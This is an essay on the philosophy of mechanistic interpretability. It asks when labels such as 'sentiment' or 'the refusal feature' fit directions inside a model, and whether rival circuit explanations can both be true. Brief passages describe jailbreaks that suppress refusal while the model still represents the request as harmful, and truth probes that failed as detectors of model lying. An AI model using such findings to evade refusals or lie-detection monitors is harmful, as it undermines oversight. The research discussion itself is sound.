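Researchers usually attach labels to their numerical results, writing that a direction "encodes gender" or that they have found "the refusal feature". The numerical claim might be that adding a vector $v$ to one layer's activations raises the refusal rate on a set of prompts from 5% to 80%. Anyone with the model, the vector and the prompts can check this, and calling $v$ "direction 17" would not change whether it is true. The label adds the claim that $v$ stands for refusal, which the refusal rates alone do not settle.

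Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. This makes the two easy to confuse. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. An intervention changes the vehicle, so a claim about content needs some further fact that connects the vehicle to that property rather than another.

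In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for an internal state to represent a property, which Geiger, Harding and Icard also use. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A good test case is the direction for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). *Negative Before Positive* (2026) examines whether the causal role of such directions differs between layers.

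### Information

Let $Z$ be the sentiment of a text and $h$ the activation. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\,|\,h)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A researcher can estimate the mutual information by training a probe to predict sentiment from the activation and testing it on new texts. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss $L$ cannot be lower than $H(Z\,|\,h)$, so the mutual information is at least $H(Z) - L$. If half the texts are positive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.2 bits means the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about sentiment. The researcher can test the direction alone by giving the probe only the activation's component along it.

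This criterion is easy to meet. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, somebody could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Information alone also does not determine which end of a direction means "positive". A direction whose sign is the opposite of the sentiment on every text carries the full 1 bit, just like one whose sign always matches.

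### Use

Harding proposes testing for use with an intervention that makes the property harder to read from the activation but leaves other properties as readable as before. If the system uses the information, its performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using the information that the subject is singular. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may be worse, but the change is not evidence that it was using information about number.

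The sentiment study used patching instead. The researchers prompted the model to classify a text's sentiment and measured the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative". They had used distributed alignment search to learn a direction from a few simple examples. When they swapped the activation along that direction in a single layer, the answer flipped 53.5% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction also made the text the model generated increasingly negative, though still fairly coherent.

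These results are good evidence that the direction influences how the model classifies and expresses sentiment. They do not rule out that the direction also encodes something else, such as how formal the text is. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that the intervention hardly changes their predictions. Researchers cannot test every property, so they have to choose the ones that appear in plausible rival explanations. Some change in these predictions is unavoidable, and random interventions of the same size show how much to expect.

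### Misrepresentation

Harding includes the third criterion because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In a hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while holding other properties steady. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation misrepresented the word.

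Negation provides suitable cases for sentiment. The sentiment study included 27 negation examples, such as "You never fail", and measured how the activation along the direction changed at the negated word. Suppose a model's activation along the direction stays negative on this sentence and the model answers "Negative". If changing the activation to a positive value corrects the answer, we can say that the activation misrepresented the sentence.

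Mutual information allows for such errors because it is an average. If the direction's sign is right on 90% of positive texts and 90% of negative texts, it still carries 0.53 bits. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, under which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing something always required carrying information in this sense.

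Misrepresentation is harder to explain if a state's content comes only from its causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a state in the network inherits its content from the corresponding variable in an algorithm that abstracts the network. But an algorithm that reproduces the network's errors fits better than one under which they count as errors. In the example, one algorithm computes sentiment, and the network departs from it on "You never fail". Another checks for negative words such as "fail", and the network matches it. Under the second algorithm, the state correctly registered a negative word, so it didn't misrepresent anything. If the best fit determines the content, every apparent error can be redescribed as correct in this way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because one can always describe the content as "negative, or positive but containing a word like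 'fail'".

The correction experiment cannot show which of the two descriptions is true, because switching the state to its other value changes the answer to "Positive" whether that value means "positive sentiment" or "no negative word".

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some algorithms to others that fit more closely. They mention two possible reasons for the preference: a larger system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm may predict more. Either reason would make the choice partly empirical. For example, if the state tracks negative words, the model should also fail on "no complaints" and "hardly a flaw", whereas we would expect more scattered errors if the state tracks sentiment but is occasionally wrong.

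Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the criterion. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round goes astray. Yetman concludes that correct and incorrect representation do not by themselves explain success and failure. This is right, but it hardly counts against Harding, since the highway map still misrepresents the side streets and Harding says only that misrepresentation typically leads to worse performance. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for beliefs, also omits a separate misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

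### Properties that always occur together

A label can pass these tests and still be wrong if two properties always occur together in the data. Suppose every positive text in a dataset is a restaurant review and every negative text is a film review. The table shows the value an internal state would have under each of three hypotheses about what it tracks.

| Text | In the dataset? | Sentiment | Topic | An equal mix of both |
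|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive restaurant review | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Negative film review | Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negative restaurant review | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Positive film review | No | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe for sentiment and a probe for topic would both score 100% on this dataset, because the two properties are perfectly correlated in it. Patching may not distinguish them either. If the model has learned to judge these reviews by topic, swapping the topic flips its answer, just as swapping the sentiment would if it judged them by sentiment. An intervention breaks the link between an activation and its usual causes, but a replacement value taken from the same dataset still carries both properties.

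If the state tracks only sentiment or only topic, one label is correct, and a few negative restaurant reviews would show the researcher which. If the state is a mix of the two, perhaps because the training data also never separated them, neither label is correct, and "sentiment" is at best shorthand for how the state behaves on this dataset.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a variant of sparse autoencoders that learns from pairs of texts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary between the paired texts. If sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot recover them separately. Even when it succeeds, it is guaranteed to recover the variables only up to order and scale. It can therefore separate sentiment from topic without indicating which is which, so someone has to look at examples to name them.

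Harmfulness and refusal are a real example of properties that usually occur together, because models mostly refuse harmful requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. These jailbreaks separate refusal from harmfulness, as negative restaurant reviews separate sentiment from topic.

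Calling something "the refusal feature" also implies that there is only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. Whether there is one refusal feature or 11 therefore depends on whether we count directions or their effects under steering. A direction may also be the wrong thing to name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes concepts that occupy curved surfaces in activation space and that sparse autoencoders split into many partly redundant features.

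### What the available tests can distinguish

Joshi and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in general, what a researcher can identify depends on the interactions they have tried. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Evidence therefore narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that predict the same results for every test so far. In the review dataset, "sentiment", "topic" and "an equal mix" form one such class.

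Training objectives leave the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose an autoencoder represents speech with one internal variable and music with another. If we blend the two variables and have the decoder undo the blend, the reconstruction stays the same. Reconstruction error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the separate variables to the blended ones.

This limits what researchers can know, but it does not make the truth relative. Joshi and colleagues likewise describe identifiability as a matter of what can be recovered, not what exists. A state that tracks sentiment does so before anyone tests it on a negative restaurant review, because the weights already determine how it would respond.

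### Whether the choice of variables is subjective

A more sceptical argument concerns the variables themselves. Causal inference starts from well-defined variables, but its methods don't supply them or check that they mean what the researcher intends. The choice of variables limits which hypotheses the researcher can state and therefore test. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness without added legal risk for the company" are different variables, and a causal graph doesn't show which one to study. Somebody has to look at examples and judge whether the variable matches the concept. On this view, that judgement is subjective, and a more precise intervention doesn't remove the need for it.

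Researchers still have to use judgement when they leave the choice to an algorithm. An unsupervised method needs an input format and an assumption such as sparsity or independence, and researchers decide whether the assumption is reasonable partly by checking the results against cases where they already know what looks right.

The argument resembles Hernán and Taubman's complaint that "obesity" does not specify an intervention. It also has a precedent in statistics. In 1991 David Freedman praised John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854, in which Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Freedman thought no statistical technique could replace such work. The equivalent for language models would be to define each variable in ordinary words, have people check a sample of the labels, and publish the definition and labelling procedure with the code.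 Others could then dispute or refine the variable.

Researchers choose variables before they estimate effects. People also choose every other term they use to describe the world, including "temperature" and "household", so this is not a defect specific to causal claims. Two researchers who define "helpful" differently are studying different variables and can both be right. But once a researcher has defined helpfulness and labelled the texts, they can't choose whether a given direction predicts the labels.

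Functionalists, who hold that a state's content depends on its causal role, can partly answer the sceptic. In the algorithm that compares two pairs of items, the way the variable $B_2$ depends on the inputs and affects the answer makes it represent whether the items in the second pair are equal, so nobody has to judge this by inspecting $B_2$. But Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and a state's role still depends on which mappings are allowed. Functionalism therefore reduces the need for judgement without removing it. How much judgement remains depends on the property, since people often disagree about whether an answer is helpful but hardly ever about whether a noun is plural.

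### Labels as predictions

A label also commits the researcher to predictions about new inputs. If the child who compares faces failed to compare arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that $B_2$ represents at best sameness within some limited domain. They give a similar example of a language model judging whether a price lies between two numbers. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, so a variable that fits the label should work for Turkish lira as well as for Canadian dollars.

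All the sentences in the Treebank come from film reviews, so the sentiment direction's success there does not by itself show that the direction tracks sentiment in complaints about a hotel. A test on such complaints still needs people to say which ones are negative, so the sceptic is right that human judgement is always needed. But people can label the complaints before anyone runs the model, and the model's activations may then not match the labels.

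### Stating the interest

Researchers' interests affect how they label internal variables. Harding defines representation relative to a task, and lets explanatory interests determine how much evidence is enough to call something a representation. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts, because a division that helps researchers control outputs may not help them detect deception. Joshi and colleagues suggest that how finely variables must be separated depends on the purpose. Steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual variables.

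A label can depend on a researcher's interests and still be true. "This direction encodes sentiment" is incomplete in the same way as "this head matters", and stating the interest completes it. A full version might read: "On English film and restaurant reviews, the sign of this direction agrees with the majority of three human raters at least 90% of the time, and swapping it changes the model's verdict in at least half of the cases but hardly affects probes for topic." The choice of reviews, raters and thresholds reflects what the researcher wants to know, but the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on what they hope to find.

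A narrower claim also explains less, which is why Yetman objects to Harding's task-relativity. In Yetman's example, having a map of Toronto should explain how someone finds their way between any two places in the city, not just along one route. A researcher who wants "sentiment" to explain a model's behaviour across many tasks can still make the general claim, but has to test it on many tasks.

A label can also fail at the purpose it was meant to serve. Joshi and colleagues use this point against the view that interpretability needs only practical success. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the test but lead to failure at the real goal. Williams and colleagues recount, for example, that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and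 described this as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the probes often relied on features that went along with truth in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. The probes were therefore not a reliable way to catch a model lying, however well they scored on the original data. Marks and Tegmark later built new datasets to address the problem, and showed that shifting activations along the directions they found made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. For statements like those in their datasets, this is much better evidence for the label "truth".

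## Whether rival explanations of the same behaviour can both be true

"This circuit is sufficient for indirect object identification (IOI)" is an effect claim. It means that the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated in a stated way. Any number of circuits can meet that condition. "This is the circuit for IOI" also implies that no other circuit qualifies, so it can be true of at most one.

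Several circuits may each be sufficient for a behaviour without any of them being "the circuit" for it. If a network computes its answer twice and needs only one of the results, as in an OR gate, each half is sufficient. But both are active in ordinary runs, so neither is the circuit, and a correct account of the mechanism has to mention both. A test of sufficiency therefore cannot show that a circuit is "the circuit", and finding a second sufficient circuit doesn't produce two true accounts of the mechanism.

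### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the field's tests, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret its parts, or choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Each approach raises two questions about uniqueness. The table gives the answers for one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1).

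| Question | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | Right answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 circuits |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Each neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Is there only one algorithm? | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | Both algorithms tested |
| Is an algorithm in only one place? | The same, for different groups of neurons | 159 alignments for the two algorithms together |

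A neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher chooses where to divide its values. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Counting 1 and 2 as "on" makes it an OR gate, and counting only 2 as "on" makes it an AND gate.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

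Méloux and colleagues call most of these explanations incompatible. By their definition, two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or different locations. This is weaker than contradiction, because a network that computes its answer twice has the algorithm in two places, and two explanations that each name one of them can both be true.

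### Separate circuits in GPT-2 small

Researchers have found many different circuits for the same behaviour in language models as well as in toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On IOI they obtained circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of all the connections in either. Twenty circuits found in this way had an average accuracy of 99.6% and shared only 11 connections.

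Chen and colleagues' experiments do not establish their conclusion that several mechanisms for IOI are active side by side in ordinary runs, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. They tested each circuit by setting every connection outside it to zero, which puts the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary runs. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit's success in isolation is poor evidence of what it does in the intact model.

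Despite their low overlap, the circuits also share a common core. Eleven connections appear in all twenty circuits, whereas we would expect none to if the searches had picked connections at random. Those 11 alone were enough for over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone for 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 usually lowers the right name's logit. When the inputs that steer its attention are cut off, it may lower the logit of every name in the sentence, and the repeated name's about twice as much. That would favour the right name through a shortcut very different from the mechanism Wang and colleagues described.

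Whether a task needs this core depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections, their searches found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. When they searched separately for each order of the names, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the core.

### One model, seven choices of method

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about IOI in GPT-2 small if they used the same tool with different reasonable settings. Mahale varied seven settings, using options from published implementations: the search method, the ablation, the corrupted sentences, the outcome measure, the size cutoff, the prompt wording and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement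 about which layers dominate it and how widely it is spread.

If $n_c$ circuits lead to statement $c$ and there are $N$ circuits in all, the probability that two of them lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, where the highest possible value for nine statements is about 89%. Fixing the outcome measure reduced this to 59.4%, a larger drop than from fixing any other choice. Mahale also left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes.

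The two most common statements, "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and over a quarter had 10,000. A small circuit near the output could be part of a large one that lies mostly in early layers. Each statement would then be true of its own circuit, although Mahale says that they contradict each other. They do so only if both are about where the model does most of its computation, measured in the same way. Differences in size cannot explain the remaining 27.1%, although those statements too may describe circuits found with different ablations or outcome measures.

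The study covers one model and one task. Three of the four outcome measures also failed to produce a circuit in most combinations, so the surviving circuits were unevenly distributed.

### Subsets of a neuron group

The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and different neurons. One test question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires the model to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar.

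For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An intervention flips the answer if it gives the intermediate answer a higher logit than the final answer. Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset.

| Model | Whole group flips the answer | Size of the smallest subset that flips it | Separate subsets each flip it |
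|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. Subsets with no neuron in common existed more often when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and so treats this finding as exploratory.

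The pattern is plausible because the neurons' effects roughly added up. When one answer leads by a small margin, a small change is enough to flip it, and more subsets can produce a small change than a large one. Two separate subsets that each flip the answer are therefore not rival mechanisms, since each contributes enough to cross a threshold. A stricter threshold would leave fewer such subsets in the same model. The counts don't cover neurons outside the 12 that Yavuz selected.

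### Truth, identification and validation

A mechanism claim can be true even if nobody can show that it is. Evidence identifies the mechanism if, together with stated assumptions, it rules out every rival. Validation only requires an explanation to pass a test. All 85 XOR circuits pass the sufficiency test, so the test identifies none of them as the circuit.

Yavuz gives an example of how much validation can leave unsettled. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also appeared on reworded and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons passed several standard checks, yet there was no sign that they carried information about the particular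 country.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should list the assumptions that connect interventional results to their conclusions. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. This is necessary for claims about the circuit but not for claims about a single fully specified patch.

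Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and report that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Depending on the coding rule, 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating such assumptions. The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate audit of ten papers, a single coder also searched the main texts and again found no dedicated section, although six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

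### Rivals that contradict each other

A small network shows how explanations can look like rivals and still both be true. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are binary, and its answer is 1 if $y$ is positive:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network computes XOR. Consider three explanations of how it does so:

| Explanation | What the hidden units hold | True? |
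|---|---|---|
| Counting | $h_1$ is the number of 1s, and $h_2$ records whether there are two | Yes |
| OR and AND | $h_1$ records whether there is at least one 1, and $h_2$ whether there are two | Yes |
| One-sided | One unit records "$a$ but not $b$", the other "$b$ but not $a$" | No |

The OR and AND explanation follows from the counting explanation if we merge the counts 1 and 2. We can merge them because they have the same effect on the answer. When $h_2$ is 0, they give $y = 1$ and $y = 2$, both positive, and when $h_2$ is 1, they give −1 and 0, neither of which is positive. The one-sided explanation contradicts the other two. The hidden units have the same values for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither unit can record "$a$ but not $b$". All three algorithms give the right answers, so a researcher has to look inside the network to reject the false one.

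Two explanations of the same network contradict each other if they give different answers to the same question, with the inputs, the intervention and the measure held fixed. Circuits A and B can both be sufficient for a task. But the claim that circuit A contains every connection the model uses for the task contradicts the same claim about a different circuit B, and both claims may be false. "The algorithm is in these neurons" contradicts "the algorithm is in those neurons" only if one of the claims adds that the algorithm is nowhere else.

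### Whether more constraints would leave one explanation

One response to the long lists of rival explanations is that only one is right and stricter tests will find it. Stricter tests do help. Using the search method Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when the circuits only had to favour the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

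Simplicity is less useful as a constraint. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they ask why one additional node should disqualify an entirely different account. They see more promise in causal abstraction, if researchers account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also raise the possibility that no evidence can decide between some explanations, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. This is less of a worry for networks than for physics, because researchers can set any activation to any value. If two explanations predict different results from an intervention, an experiment can distinguish them.

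However, no test can eliminate a true explanation. The counting explanation and the OR and AND explanation will both remain unless researchers decide to prefer the more detailed one. If they always prefer more detail, they end up with the complete list of the network's operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a list the straightforward explanation, which is always available but too long to explain much.

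Researchers can also make "the circuit" unique by definition. They might define it as every connection whose removal from the intact model lowers the mean logit difference by more than 0.1, for a stated ablation and set of sentences. Exactly one set of connections fits that definition, even if many circuits are sufficient. That set would leave out redundant connections, so it may not be sufficient.

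### Explanations that are true up to equivalence

A more modest position is that a discovered circuit is one of a class of interchangeable circuits, and that only claims about the class are justified. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to repeat a sequence of tokens, and only the tokens' frequency in the training data varied. The circuits differed, but connections found with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by the circuits for most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

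Mahale tested whether the IOI circuits were interchangeable in this sense, which would mean that they succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed hardly more than unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. Some of these circuits are not serious rivals, because circuits of the least accurate size were right only about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Circuits of the most accurate size were right about 95% of the time, and their low kappa means that they failed on different sentences. GPT-2 small itself almost never fails on IOI, so most of these failures come from cutting the circuit out of the model. Circuits can therefore be interchangeable on average without being interchangeable on each input, so anyone making a claim about a class of circuits has to specify which kind of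 equivalence they mean.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two algorithmic interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The counting explanation and the OR-and-AND explanation are not equivalent by this definition. A network whose first unit outputs 1 whether the input contains one 1 or two would fit the OR-and-AND explanation, but that unit would not hold the count. Two explanations can therefore be true of the same network without being equivalent.

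To estimate equivalence, Sun and Toneva make variants of each model and check how closely their internal representations can be matched by linear maps. They tested this on transformers built to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. A score near 1 means the representations do not distinguish the two algorithms. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For trained models, Sun and Toneva make the variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so the method needs a circuit to start from, and its result could depend on which circuit is chosen.

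### Explanations at different levels

Williams and colleagues argue against a single true decomposition with examples from biology, where mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a single step in an account of a brain circuit, while another account explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts can be true, and neither is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting, in which sparse autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations into fewer or more features. The splitting may only reflect a choice about how much detail to include, though researchers often see it as a failure to find the true features.

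This view is plainly right about the counting explanation and the OR and AND explanation, but it does not reconcile every pair of rivals. Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the method of simplification fixed, so differences in purpose cannot explain why they found so many explanations. Some of those explanations may be true together because the network is redundant, and others may be false. The one-sided explanation of the XOR network predicts every answer correctly and might satisfy someone who needs only those predictions, but no purpose would make it true. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and understanding, and the one-sided explanation would fail that standard too once somebody intervened on the hidden units.

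### Whether networks contain their own explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the realist view that a trained network already contains an explanation for researchers to extract. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. A proposed explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. A circuit or algorithm that only reproduces the outputs does not meet this standard.

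This kind of faithfulness is well defined once an alignment map specifies how the explanation's variables correspond to activations. An algorithm with a single true-or-false variable has no activations of its own, so the definition needs such a map. If any map is allowed, however, almost any algorithm would pass. Matching activations does not establish causes either. In the three-unit network with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, only the third unit affects the output, but an explanation in which the first unit does so instead predicts the same activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such cases elsewhere in the paper by requiring the causal structure to match at every stage.

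Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique. They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. They apply the argument first to neural networks and then to explanations of them. By this argument, an explanation that predicts the activations layer by layer and holds up under intervention is probably close to the ur-explanation.

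The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately true, but not that it is the only true one. The counting explanation and the OR-and-AND explanation both succeed, and both are true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, including how much precision they need. Their realism therefore allows several true explanations of the same behaviour, as long as each matches what the network does at the level of detail it describes.
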